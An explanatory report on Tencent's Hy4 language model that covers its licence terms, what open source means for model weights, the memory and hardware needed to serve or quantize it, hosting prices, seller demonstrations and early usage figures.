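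The older Tencent terms would allow the American cloud to operate, but it would have to give customers a copy of the agreement, hold them to the acceptable-use rules, and tell them clearly who provides the service and that Tencent is not involved. It would also have to keep out customers from the excluded countries. Checking billing addresses would catch most of them, but not a German employee who uses the American parent company's account. A cloud owned by one of the largest internet companies would probably exceed the user limit and need Tencent's approval first.

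Under Apache 2.0, a developer who publishes a fine-tuned version of Hy4 must include the licence in the new repository, note the changes and keep Tencent's notices. The developer can charge for the new model, add their own terms to the changes and keep the training data private.

Under a licence like the older one, the developer could not release the fine-tuned model under Apache 2.0, because Tencent's restrictions would still apply to everyone who received it. The older terms also allow distribution only within the permitted territory, while an ordinary public repository on Hugging Face is open to people everywhere. The developer would have to restrict access by country or risk breaching the licence.

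The conflict between the reports matters most to the developer. If TechNode is right about the flagship and Local Model Watch is right about the base model, the German firm and the American cloud can rely on Apache 2.0, because both want the instruct model. Someone planning extensive retraining would normally prefer Hy4-base, which would come with the stricter terms.

### Open weights and open source

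Tencent calls Hy4 "open-source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Its definition requires that anyone may use, study, change and share the software for any purpose, and that the developer provide the source code, the form in which a programmer would normally change the program. A licence that excludes whole countries does not meet the first requirement.

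The OSI has approved Apache 2.0, but that approval doesn't extend to everything a company releases under the licence. The licence lets people use what they receive, but it doesn't oblige Tencent to release anything else. A company could release a compiled program under Apache 2.0 and keep the source code secret, and users would then have permission to modify the program but no practical way to do so.

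It is less obvious what the source of a language model is. The OSI's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to publish data that they can't legally share, but they must describe it and explain how they obtained and processed it.

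Tencent apparently released neither the pre-training code nor the training data, so Hy4 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI, even if every file is under Apache 2.0. While preparing the definition, the OSI examined Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released under the same licence, and concluded that it did not qualify. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, qualified because Ai2 also published its data and training code.

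Some developers think this standard is too strict. Hardly anyone could afford to train a 770-billion-parameter model from scratch, and people who adapt one nearly always start from the weights, so the weights are arguably the form in which people modify it. This argument is good for fine-tuning but weaker for study, which the OSI also counts as a basic freedom. A researcher with only the weights can't check whether Tencent trained Hy4 on a benchmark's answers, or how thoroughly it removed material on hacking from the training data. Other critics, including some free-software advocates, think the standard is too lenient because it doesn't require the data itself.

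The European Union's AI Act uses a looser test. It spares developers of general-purpose models some paperwork if they publish the weights under a free and open licence, together with information about the model's architecture and use. They don't have to release the training code or data, so Hy4 under Apache 2.0 might count as open source under the Act but not under the OSI's definition. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 49 billion active parameters would reach that threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so Hy4 could easily be above the threshold, and Tencent would then not get the exemption even under Apache 2.0.

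## The hardware needed to run Hy4

The main obstacle to running Hy4 is memory. The model uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, but any token may need any expert, so a server has to keep all 770 billion parameters where it can access them quickly. Ideally, this is the graphics processors' own memory, which is many times faster than a computer's ordinary memory.

vLLM's and SGLang's own public recipes, which give most of the measured figures below, cover Hy4 preview.

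### Two bytes or one per weight

BF16 takes two bytes per weight, so the language model needs 770 billion × 2 bytes, or 1.54 TB. Willison put the preview's download at 1.56 TB. The extra 20 GB matches the size of the preview's drafting layer, whose 10 billion parameters Tencent counts separately.

FP8 takes one byte per weight, which halves the total to 0.77 TB. One byte has only 256 possible values, too few to represent both very small and very large weights well. MXFP8, the variant Tencent used for the preview, addresses this by giving each group of 32 weights a shared one-byte scale factor. The scale factors add about 3 percent, bringing the total to roughly 0.79 TB.

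AI servers usually hold eight graphics processors. Eight Nvidia H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, have 640 GB in total, which isn't enough for the FP8 version. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB, which is enough for FP8 but not for BF16.

Having enough memory doesn't guarantee that the software will work. SGLang cannot run the preview's FP8 version on H200s, because its code for that format needs Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. H200 owners who use SGLang have to run the BF16 version on 16 processors in two servers. SGLang's sizing advice for the preview looks like this:

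| Nvidia processor | Memory each | FP8 version | BF16 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | Not supported | 16 processors, 131,072 tokens of context |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 processors, 262,144 tokens | 16 processors, 262,144 tokens |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4 processors, 262,144 tokens | 8 processors, 262,144 tokens |

Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory in total, 4 GB less than the BF16 weights alone require, so the BF16 version needs a second server. SGLang had tested its single-server setups end to end on real hardware but still listed its two-server setups as in progress.

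### What a server needs in practice

Actual memory use is higher than the simple calculation suggests. vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* reports that on eight AMD MI325X processors with 256 GB of memory each, the FP8 weights took 109 GiB per processor. A gibibyte (GiB) is about 1.07 GB, so the weights took 117 GB per processor and 936 GB in total, over a fifth more than 770 GB.

The scale factors explain some of the difference. Servers also tend to keep sensitive parts of a model in two-byte form, and to copy some parts onto every processor because splitting them would be slower. vLLM doesn't give a breakdown. On an H200, 117 GB of weights would leave only 24 GB free, so even with suitable software, the model would be a tight fit on eight H200s.

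The MI325X has no built-in support for MXFP8. Converting the experts to BF16 while loading them solves this, but it raised the weights to 196 GiB per processor. vLLM now leaves the experts in MXFP8 and handles the format in software. This frees 87 GiB on each processor and, in vLLM's tests, produced 13 to 23 percent more output per second with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, stayed at 96.8 percent, but the test is so easy for a model this strong that it would not reveal small losses.

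### The KV cache

The weights take the same amount of memory however many people use the server, but the KV cache grows with every conversation. The cache stores a key and a value for each token the server has processed. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is to a later one, and the value holds the information to carry over. Without the cache, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

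With ordinary attention, Hy4 preview's cache would take 5.4 TB for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens, more than three times as much as the BF16 weights. The model has 64 attention heads in each of 78 layers, and each head uses 256 numbers for a key and 256 for a value. At two bytes per number, each token would take 5.1 MB.

The preview avoids this with multi-head latent attention, another method from DeepSeek. Each layer stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token, which all 64 heads share. This takes 90 KB per token across 78 layers. SGLang's figure is about 95 KB per token including the indexer's records, which are small partly because only one layer in four runs the indexer.

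A conversation that fills the window still takes about 100 GB. The attention heads share the compressed list, so the server can't divide it among processors by head, and every processor needs its own copy. Moving from 8 to 16 processors roughly halves the weights each one holds, but each still stores the entire cache. SGLang has an experimental mode that avoids much of this duplication by having different processors handle attention for different users.

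vLLM's recipe for eight AMD MI355X processors shows how users compete for the space. These have 288 GB each, and the default limit is 262,144 tokens per request. The server also starts with the full million-token window if it may use 92 percent of the memory, and it then has room for 1.21 requests of that length. In other words, the cache holds about 1.27 million tokens in total. That is enough for one user with a full window, four users with 262,144 tokens each, or about 126 users with 10,000 each. One person who pastes in a very long document can take most of the space.

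These figures roughly agree with SGLang's estimate. The weights take about 117 GB of the 265 GB available on each processor, and a cache for 1.27 million tokens takes about 120 GB. The rest presumably goes to intermediate results and the serving software.

H200 servers have much less room for tokens. With the BF16 version spread over 16 of them, SGLang estimates room for about 260,000 tokens in total and recommends a limit of 131,072 per request, so this setup can't use the model's full million-token window. Storing the cache in FP8 roughly halves its memory use. vLLM does this in its MI325X recipe, which limits each request to 139,264 tokens.

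Long inputs are also slow to process. SGLang warns that the first response can take over 30 seconds when prompts are very large and there are many simultaneous users. It advises developers to let their programs wait up to 300 seconds before giving up, instead of the usual 30.

### The launch command

vLLM's standard command for the preview consists of `vllm serve`, the name of the FP8 model and a series of settings. The setting `--tensor-parallel-size 8` splits the model across eight processors. vLLM cuts each large grid of weights into eight parts. Each processor multiplies the input by its own part, and the processors then combine their results. They have to do this repeatedly in every layer for every token, so they need very fast connections, which is why they normally sit in one server. Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each processor a set of whole layers and requires less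 communication, but SGLang doesn't allow it for this model.

The setting `--speculative-config` turns on the preview's drafter. The drafter helps most when the server has few users, because the processors then have spare computing power to check its guesses. In a mixture-of-experts model, the checks still add some work, because a pass over four tokens may need up to 32 different experts in a layer instead of eight.

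On a busy server, the processors already have enough work, and checking the drafter's wrong guesses wastes processor time. SGLang therefore offers one setup with the drafter for chat and another without it for large batches. The drafter also reserves space for four tokens in each request, so SGLang rejects a request that would otherwise exactly fill the context window.

Two more settings specify which parsers to use. Hy4 preview writes its reasoning, answer and requests to use tools as one stream of text, with special markers between the parts. The reasoning parser separates the reasoning from the answer. The tool-call parser finds each request to use a tool, such as a web search, and converts it to a format that other programs can read. Without these parsers, a user might see pages of reasoning before the answer, and a program that needs a tool request might receive only text it can't use.

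Older parsers for Tencent's models may not work with the preview, because its markers have an unusual ending. SGLang avoids this problem by looking up the exact markers in the model's vocabulary at startup. It can't guarantee that the model will call a tool, even if the developer marks the call as required, because the parser only interprets the model's output.

`--enable-auto-tool-choice` lets the model decide when to use a tool, `--attention-backend` selects the code for sparse attention, and `--port` sets the port that receives requests.

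### What the final Hy4 adds

Image input adds very little to the memory Hy4's weights need. Local Model Watch's figure of 770 billion parameters leaves out the vision encoder (1.23 billion), the drafter DFly2 (3.3 billion) and the adapters. In BF16, the encoder takes about 2.5 GB and DFly2 about 6.6 GB, which brings the weights to roughly 1.55 TB, not counting the adapters. If DFly2 replaces the preview's 10-billion-parameter drafter, the final model is slightly smaller than the preview.

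The cache per token is probably also the same, since Local Model Watch lists the same number of layers and type of attention. But images also take up cache. If each scanned page became 1,000 tokens, a hundred pages would take almost 10 GB on every processor, in addition to the memory the encoder needs while running.

The preview's hardware advice should therefore apply to Hy4, but the preview's launch commands may not work with it. SGLang's preview setup deliberately rejects images, and the speculative decoding settings specify a drafter that Hy4 may no longer have. Tencent's instructions for the final model are a better starting point.

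### Compressing the preview further

Quantization can reduce a model to well under eight bits per weight. Most people who run models compressed this far use llama.cpp, an open-source program that works on ordinary computers as well as servers and can split a model between graphics processors and main memory. Its model files use the GGUF format.

AngelSlim, Tencent's compression project, offers two versions of the preview in *Hy4-preview-GGUF*. The safer one is a 4-bit file of 435 GiB (467 GB), which averages 4.86 bits per weight because some parts use six or more. The other mixes one- to two-bit formats with more precise ones and takes up 214 GiB (229 GB). Eight 80 GB processors can hold the larger file, and four can hold the smaller one with some space left for the cache.

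The smaller file uses a format called STQ1_0. Each weight is −d, 0 or +d, where d is a number shared by 256 weights, and exactly one weight in every group of four must be zero. The zero can be in any of four places, and the other three weights have eight possible combinations of signs, so each group has 32 possible patterns and needs five bits. The 64 groups take 40 bytes and d takes two, so 256 weights fit in 42 bytes, or 1.3125 bits each.

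The existing software set d to the largest of the 256 weights, so a single unusually large weight could distort all the others. AngelSlim instead chose the value of d that minimised the overall error, counting errors more heavily when they matter more to the model. On 1,200 rows of real expert weights, this cut the weighted squared error by 89.7 percent.

AngelSlim used STQ1_0 for only two of the three weight grids in each expert, and only in 29 layers. In the other 48 MoE layers, those two grids have about two bits per weight. The third grid has about three or four bits per weight throughout, because its errors pass directly into the rest of the model. AngelSlim kept the router at full precision, because a mistake there would send tokens to the wrong experts, and the indexer at eight bits or more. This adds little to the model's size, since the experts hold about 97 percent of the weights.

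The model generated about 20 tokens per second when run from the smaller file on eight Nvidia H20s, processors made for the Chinese market. It processed short prompts at about 205 tokens per second. If that rate held for longer inputs, a 100,000-token document would take about eight minutes to process before the model began its reply. That may be acceptable for an overnight job, but it is too slow for most conversations.

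### How much accuracy the small files lose

The Hugging Face user qtum made three other compressed versions and, in *Hy4 preview GGUF*, compared them with the BF16 original on the same machine. The table shows each version's perplexity on Wikipedia text and how often its most likely next token matched the original's.

| Version of the preview | Size | Perplexity | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
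| BF16 original | 1,436 GiB | 2.94 | – |
| IQ4_XS (about 4 bits) | 388 GiB | 3.08 | 90.5% |
| Q2_K (about 3 bits) | 270 GiB | 3.89 | 80.4% |
| IQ2_XS (about 2.4 bits) | 219 GiB | 4.96 | 73.4% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A score of three means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The 4-bit version is close to the original, but the gap grows quickly below 4 bits. At about 2.4 bits, the model's top token differs from the original's more than a quarter of the time.

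To reduce the damage, qtum first ran sample text through the full model and recorded which weights had the most effect, so that the compression could preserve them more accurately. Using this information for the Q2_K file reduced the average difference from the original's predictions by 24 percent without changing the file's size. The median difference fell by 41 percent, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one token in a thousand exceeds, fell by only 1.8 percent.

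A model that writes 20,000 tokens while working on a program will hit about 20 of those worst cases, and one wrong file name or number can spoil the result. The small files are therefore riskier for long tasks than you would expect from their average loss.

The reported benchmark losses for AngelSlim's 214 GiB file are much smaller. According to the news summary *tencent open sources compressed 770b hy4 moe model shrinking footprint to 214gb*, the score fell from 83.7 to 83.2 on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, and from 82.9 to 81.3 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. These scores could be consistent with qtum's results, because AngelSlim divides the bits differently and a model can often choose another word and still solve the task. But AngelSlim's scores are second-hand, and qtum's results are much better documented. Anyone choosing a 2-bit file would do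 well to try it on their own work before relying on it.

AngelSlim's files need a modified version of llama.cpp. The official version has supported the preview since 4 September and runs qtum's files without changes.

No comparable files for the final Hy4 appear to have been released by early December. TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026) reported on 26 November that Tencent had published GGUF files for Hy4 flash, including the vision encoder. The final Hy4's language model might not be difficult to convert, because much of its design matches the preview's. But without a working vision encoder, the converted files would lack the most obvious improvement over the preview.

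### Using ordinary memory

A machine without enough graphics memory can keep some of the weights in main memory, but it still has to store all of them. The attention weights and shared experts go in graphics memory because every token uses them, and the other experts go in main memory. On 4 December, Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) described a test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a computer with a large amount of main memory and a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of graphics memory.

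Running the model from system memory or an SSD is slow because the computer has to read roughly all the active parameters for every token. At 4.86 bits per weight, the 49 billion active parameters take up about 30 GB. A desktop computer whose memory delivers 90 GB per second could produce at most about three tokens per second. A fast SSD that reads 7 GB per second would need more than four seconds per token, although keeping frequently used experts in memory would help.

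In one experiment reported in the news summary, a laptop and a server with an A4000 graphics card together ran the 214 GiB preview file at 1.02 tokens per second. A 1,000-token answer would take about 16 minutes at that speed, and the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

### What an individual, a laboratory and a company can run

Hy4 flash is the realistic choice for an individual. Its smallest GGUF file is about 126 GiB, compared with 410 GiB for the original. Tencent reports that a Mac mini with 64 GB runs it at about 17 tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of context, using Strata, a program that reads the model's experts from the SSD as needed. Tencent's figure for a 128 GB Mac with an M5 Max processor is 47 to 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

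Part of that speed comes from speculative decoding. RigBase's *Hy4 Flash VRAM & GPU requirements*, a collection of speeds measured on home hardware, lists 37 tokens per second without it on the same kind of Mac, though with a longer context of 48,000 tokens. An older M3 Ultra with 256 GB reached 28 tokens per second.

Long documents are practical on the best home machines. In RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026), a 4-bit version of flash generated 52 to 56 tokens per second with prompts of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. It used up to 131 GB of memory and processed prompts at about 2,600 tokens per second, so a 200,000-token prompt would take a little over a minute to process.

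The same 256 GB Mac could just about hold qtum's smallest version of the preview. Most people would probably be better off running Flash at four bits at home, because the preview can't read images and that version of it has lost a lot of accuracy.

A university laboratory with one server of eight H100s can run the preview at four bits. The server has 640 GB of GPU memory, which leaves a reasonable amount for the cache after loading AngelSlim's 467 GB file or qtum's 417 GB one. To run the final Hy4 in FP8, the laboratory would need newer hardware, such as four B300s or eight B200s, going by SGLang's advice for the preview.

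Training Hy4 takes far more memory than running it. A common method of full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores gradients (the direction in which to adjust each weight) and other running records as well as the weights themselves. For Hy4 that is over 12 TB, or at least 43 B300s, not counting memory for the training examples. Most laboratories would instead use a method such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

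A company that wants to offer Hy4 to its staff would do best with a server of eight 288 GB processors. The vLLM figures suggest that, with the FP8 version, this server would have enough memory for over a hundred moderately long conversations at once, or for one that fills the context window. The memory figures don't show whether it could answer that many people quickly enough. If employees depend on the service, the company also needs a second server in case the first fails.

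Companies in China have more trouble buying Nvidia's best processors and may prefer Huawei's. vLLM's documentation explains how to run an 8-bit version of the preview on one Huawei Ascend A3 server, with the model split 16 ways. The example command allows eight requests at a time and 512 tokens of context, about a page of text. The guide recommends this setup for validation and for short requests with few users.

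## Together AI's hosted service and its two tests

Running Hy4 takes an expensive server, so most people who want to use it will pay a host. The two-sentence summary of Together AI's announcement on 20 November doesn't include a price, a context limit, a number format, or scores for the chart and browser game tests.

### What a customer buys

Together AI most likely sells Hy4 on its shared servers, through a service it calls "serverless". According to its documentation, Together AI charges these customers only for the tokens they process, with no minimum. The service evidently accepts images, since one of the tests used them, but the summary doesn't mention video.

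Together AI's *Available models*, a price list from late October, shows what customers can normally find out about a model: its context window, its number format, and the prices of new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the server has recently processed and can reuse with less computation. Several models on the list have windows of about a million tokens, so Together AI could plausibly offer Hy4's full window too. Hosts may also limit the length of a single answer. OpenRouter's *Tencent: Hy4 preview* lists a maximum of 64,000 tokens.

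Tencent published Hy4 in BF16 and FP8, but Together AI runs some large models, including GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four-bit formats. If it did the same with Hy4, customers would get a more compressed version than either Tencent released, and its answers might differ slightly. Anyone choosing Hy4 for its benchmark scores has reason to check which format Together AI uses.

### Paying by the token or by the hour

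Tencent charges $0.834 per million input tokens and about $2.50 per million output tokens, which is a reasonable stand-in for Together AI's price. The host Novita charged the same for the preview, according to the price-comparison site CloudPrice.

Suppose a company has 200 employees who each send 25 requests a day to Hy4, 22 working days a month. An average request contains 6,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and Hy4 generates 2,000 tokens in response, including its reasoning. That makes 110,000 requests a month, with 660 million input tokens and 220 million output tokens. At Tencent's price, the input and output would each cost about $550, or about $1,100 in total.

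The table shows what the same month would cost at Together AI's prices for five other models with windows of about a million tokens. The price for Step 5 comes from Together AI's *StepFun Step 5 API* (2026), a guide published on 5 December, and the others come from the October list.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, at Tencent's price | $0.834 | $2.50 | $1,100 |
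| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $1.20 | $460 |
| StepFun Step 5 | $1.00 | $2.70 | $1,250 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1,740 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1,890 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $5,280 |

Renting a server would cost far more than any of these. Based on SGLang's advice for the preview, the company would need eight B200s to run the FP8 version. Together AI rented B200s for $8.19 per processor per hour on 21 August, according to its competitor Runpod, though Together AI has also listed them at $9.29. At the lower rate, eight processors cost about $47,800 for a 730-hour month, 43 times the bill at Tencent's token price. Committing to 91 to 180 days reduces the rent to about $39,700 a month.

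The company could rent the server for only the 176 working hours in a month. That would cost about $11,500, but someone would have to load the model every morning, and a server might not be available. Older processors don't help much either. GMI Cloud, another American host, rents H200s for only $2.60 an hour, but SGLang needs 16 of them to run the preview, which comes to about $30,400 a month.

GMI Cloud recommends paying by the token for unpredictable traffic and renting a cluster for a steady, high volume. For renting to match Tencent's token price, the company in this example would need 43 times as much traffic, and the server would have to generate about 3,600 tokens per second, day and night. At 50 tokens per second per user, that would be about 73 answers at once.

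Eight B200s could only just do that. In vLLM's test of the preview on AMD hardware, the FP8 weights took up 117 GB per processor, which would leave about 60 GB of a B200's 180 GB for the cache and everything else. That is enough for at most roughly 80 conversations of 8,000 tokens, so the server would break even only if it ran near its limit day and night. A host can keep its machines busy more easily because it has many customers, often in different time zones.

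A company may still have good reasons to rent, such as running its own fine-tuned version of Hy4 or controlling the number format. But for ordinary office use, paying by the token is much cheaper, and would be even if Together AI charged several times Tencent's price.

### The chart test

In the first test, Together AI had Hy4 extract the data from an image of a chart and rebuild the chart. The preview was text-only, so it could not have done this. Together AI's summary doesn't identify the chart, quote the prompt or report how closely the copy matched the original. It also leaves out the settings, how long the test took and what it cost.

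To copy a chart, a model has to read its text, including the title, the legend and the numbers along the axes. A tester can easily score this by counting the labels the model reproduced exactly or, if small slips don't matter, the characters it got wrong.

Estimating the values is usually harder. If a bar ends between the marks for 40 and 50, the model has to judge its height against the scale. The tester needs the original data to measure the error. Reading 42 when the true value is 40, for example, is an error of 5 percent, which is about the most that chart-reading benchmarks usually allow. For values near zero, it makes more sense to measure the error as a share of the axis's range.

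Misreading the scale can cause much bigger errors. On a logarithmic axis, a point halfway between 10 and 100 represents about 32, but a model that read the axis as linear would report 55. A model can also read every number correctly but match them to the wrong lines in the legend, so the tester has to check each value together with its label. If the chart prints a number above every bar, the model hardly has to estimate anything.

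Redrawing the chart is mostly a programming task, since the model normally writes code to plot the numbers it extracted. The tester should compare the new chart with those numbers, looking for missing bars, bars in the wrong order or an axis that starts in the wrong place. Comparing it with the original chart would count each misread value twice, once as a reading error and once as a drawing error.

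Comparing the two charts by eye can miss errors in the data. On a chart 400 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 100, reading 42 instead of 40 moves the top of a bar by only eight pixels. Most people wouldn't notice, but the number would still be wrong. A convincing copy would therefore show that Hy4 had understood the kind of chart and its general shape, but not that its numbers were reliable. To check the numbers, a tester would need dozens of charts made from new data, so that the model couldn't remember the figures from its training.

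### The browser game test

In the second test, Hy4 generated a browser game from one prompt. In its summary, Together AI doesn't name the game or give the prompt, settings, time or cost. It also doesn't mention any errors or say whether the first version worked.

"One prompt" could mean that Hy4 wrote the whole game in a single answer, or that it worked as an agent, writing files, running the game and fixing mistakes over many steps without further instructions. Both would test its ability to write code, but only the second would test whether it can find its own mistakes.

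A program can check whether a game runs by opening it in a browser, pressing some keys, and recording any error messages or freezes. But a game can run without errors and still not meet the request. For example, the prompt might ask for a snake that dies when it hits its own tail, and the game might let the snake pass through it. To catch this, the tester would turn the prompt into a list of requirements, ideally before seeing the game, and then check each one. Someone would also have to play the game, because it could meet every requirement and still be too fast to play.

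It would also help to know which game Together AI chose. Code for Snake, Tetris and Breakout is common on the web, so a model can produce a good version of these games largely from memory. A game with unusual rules would better test whether Hy4 can follow a description.

Together AI makes money when people use Hy4, and it chose both tasks. Its summary doesn't mention repeated trials or other models. Without repeated trials, one success proves very little. A model that produced a working game only half the time would have a seven in eight chance of producing at least one in three attempts, so a company that showed only its best result would usually have a success to show. And without a comparison, readers can't tell whether Hy4 did better than a cheaper model would have.

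Together AI gave more useful details about another model that same week. In *Qwen4 Max is live on Together AI*, Together AI (2026) reported sending Alibaba's model a bug report and an entire repository in one request. The model's patch passed the project's tests and cost 69 cents. This is also a single example chosen by a seller, but it includes a clear test of success and a price.

Larger tests show that a model's programming ability can vary widely from task to task. Vals AI's results, which OpenRouter republishes, give the preview 77.5 percent on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building web applications, but 8.1 percent on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks and zero on ProgramBench. Making a browser game is much closer to the work in Vibe Code Bench, so a good game would be weak evidence of ability in other kinds of programming.

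### GMI Cloud's games in August

GMI Cloud published a much more detailed test of the preview on 28 August, the day the preview was released. Roan Weigert (2026), who leads the company's developer relations, described it in *Hy4: Two Games, 185 Steps, and 51 Tests It Wrote Itself*. GMI Cloud sells access to the preview, so this too is a seller's demonstration. For each build, Weigert gave the model a short description and an empty folder, and required it to create all the graphics in code.

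The first build was a side-scrolling platform game in the style of Crash Bandicoot. The model took 116 steps and wrote three files, including a script of 1,634 lines. The game had menus, several kinds of crates, enemies, checkpoints, sound and touch controls. The second build, which took 69 steps, was an animated 3D figure resembling Spider-Man. It could walk, run and jump but wasn't part of a game, so describing the builds as "two games" overstates the result.

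Weigert reported that the first version of each build worked. The prototype 3D figure looked rough, with dark lighting and a body made of simple shapes.

The 51 tests covered only the 3D figure. The preview couldn't view its own work, so it wrote a program to test the figure's skeleton, poses and movement. Weigert ran it, and all 51 tests passed. One test confirmed that the figure's foot stayed on the ground while it walked, and another that holding down the jump key produced only one jump. The preview also listed ten things for a person to judge, such as whether the figure looked like the intended character.

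The checks were useful because they could catch real mistakes in the skeleton and movement code. But if a model misinterprets the request, its tests will probably repeat the mistake. In one check, the figure jumped 1.250 metres, the height the model had put in the settings. This showed that the code worked as the model had designed it, but a person would still have to decide whether the jump was any good. Weigert was right to treat the tests and the list for human judges as complementary.

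The article also gives enough figures to estimate the cost of this kind of work:

| | Platform game | 3D figure |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 193,793 | 167,511 |
| Cached input tokens | 10,664,768 | 5,678,848 |
| Visible output tokens | 53,328 | 36,531 |
| Reasoning tokens | 73,349 | 60,246 |
| Estimated cost | $0.93 | $0.62 |

The estimates use the prices that most hosts on OpenRouter charged for the preview, including $0.042 per million cached tokens. The cached input is so large because an agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Without the discount for cached input, the platform game would have cost about $9.40, so the price of cached input is very important to anyone who plans to use Hy4 as an agent on Together AI.

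At these prices, reasoning would account for only about a fifth of the cost of the platform game and a quarter of the cost of the 3D figure, although Weigert wrote that it accounts for most of what a user pays. Cached input would be the largest cost in both. Reasoning made up about 60 percent of the tokens the model wrote, so it probably accounted for much of the waiting time.

GMI Cloud's test is better evidence than Together AI's summary because it describes the requests, the results and some of the faults. But it covers only two builds, with no repeats and no other model for comparison, and a model that succeeds half the time would succeed on both builds one time in four. The test also used the preview, and the final Hy4 may do better on visual work because it can process screenshots.

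### Prompts on another company's machines

A customer using a host can start using Hy4 within minutes, stop paying at any time, and switch hosts fairly easily because others offer the same model. But the customer depends on the host for speed and reliability. The six hosts that OpenRouter listed for the preview in November generated between 24 and 71 tokens per second, and five of them charged almost the same price.

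If Together AI runs the model on its own machines, Tencent doesn't receive the prompts. Some companies would rather send prompts to an American host than to Tencent, but sending them to any outside company is a problem for others, particularly if the prompts contain medical records, unpublished code or a client's documents.

Together AI sells some models, which it calls passthrough models, by forwarding requests to other companies. Those companies handle the prompts under their own data policies. Hy4 is probably not one of these models, because Together AI can download the weights and run the model itself. A customer can check by sending a harmless request with zero data retention on. Under this setting, which is the default for new organisations, Together AI doesn't store prompts or answers, and passthrough models return an error.

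Customers who need their prompts processed in the United States can send them to a separate address for 25 percent more. In the example above, that would raise the monthly bill from $1,100 to about $1,375 if Together AI charged Tencent's price and offered this option for Hy4.

Settings like these reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a server has to hold a prompt in memory while processing it. In November, Together AI notified customers that some of the prompts they had sent to its serverless service in June and July had leaked (*Security event*, 2026). The notice's summary doesn't state the cause, how many customers were affected or who could see the prompts.

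None of them can have been prompts to Hy4, since even the preview came out only at the end of August. But the leak involved the type of service Together AI probably uses to offer Hy4, and customers heard about the leak more than three months after the last affected requests. Without knowing the cause, they can't tell whether zero data retention would have protected them. A company that can't accept that risk would have to run Hy4 on its own hardware. Renting a whole server would keep other customers off it, but the host would still own it.

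## Who used Hy4 in the first two weeks

People could use Hy4 through Tencent's own apps and paid interface, through another company's servers, or by downloading the weights and running them privately. News reports on the model's popularity often mix up these kinds of use. Tencent has given large figures for its own products, and OpenRouter publishes weekly token counts, but there is very little evidence of how many people ran the downloaded weights.

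### Demand in Tencent's own products

On launch day, 4 November, many users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office assistant, hit their usage limits. TechNode reported that by the next day Tencent had expanded the computing capacity for Hy4 tenfold and raised the free allowances. Tencent didn't give the starting capacity, so the absolute increase is unknown. Some of this demand was for free use, and it came 15 days before anyone could download the model.

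Tencent later said that Hy4 flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day, TechNode reported on 19 November. That is about five times as many as flash processed on OpenRouter in its first week, so most of them probably went through Tencent's own products. The figure is for the smaller model and excludes downloaded copies running on other people's machines, whose tokens Tencent can't count.

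### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter forwards each request to one of the companies that host the chosen model. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out use through developers' own interfaces, apps and private servers. The figures therefore don't measure market share.

The preview is an example of third-party hosting of a Tencent model. OpenRouter listed six hosts for it: Tencent Cloud, GMI Cloud, DeepInfra, Novita, SiliconFlow and Venice. The busiest host handled 48.9 percent of the tokens and the second busiest handled 30.7 percent. Even if Tencent was the busiest, the other five together handled just over half, so the open weights had brought other companies substantial business.

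The preview reached first place in the week to 6 September with 14.7 trillion tokens, about 13 percent of OpenRouter's total, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手*, part of a weekly series on a Chinese technology site. The final Hy4 replaced it in November:

| Week ending | Hy4, trillion tokens | Hy4 flash, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November | 12.8 (4th place) | – |
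| 15 November | 18.1 (2nd place) | – |
| 22 November | at most 8.4 | 10.2 (4th place) |
| 29 November | less than 4.4 | 26.6 (2nd place) |
| 6 December | less than 4.7 | 10.7 (4th place) |

The figures for the first two weeks come from two DoNews articles, *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜* and *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*. Hy4's weekly traffic rose 41 percent in the second week because the model had been available for only five days of the first, while its daily traffic stayed at about 2.6 trillion tokens. All of this traffic presumably ran on Tencent's machines, since no other company had the weights yet.

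Hy4's maximum usage in the later weeks can be calculated from the published rankings. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111.16 trillion tokens. Yicai Global names four of them, which account for 102.8 trillion, so Hy4 processed at most 8.4 trillion.

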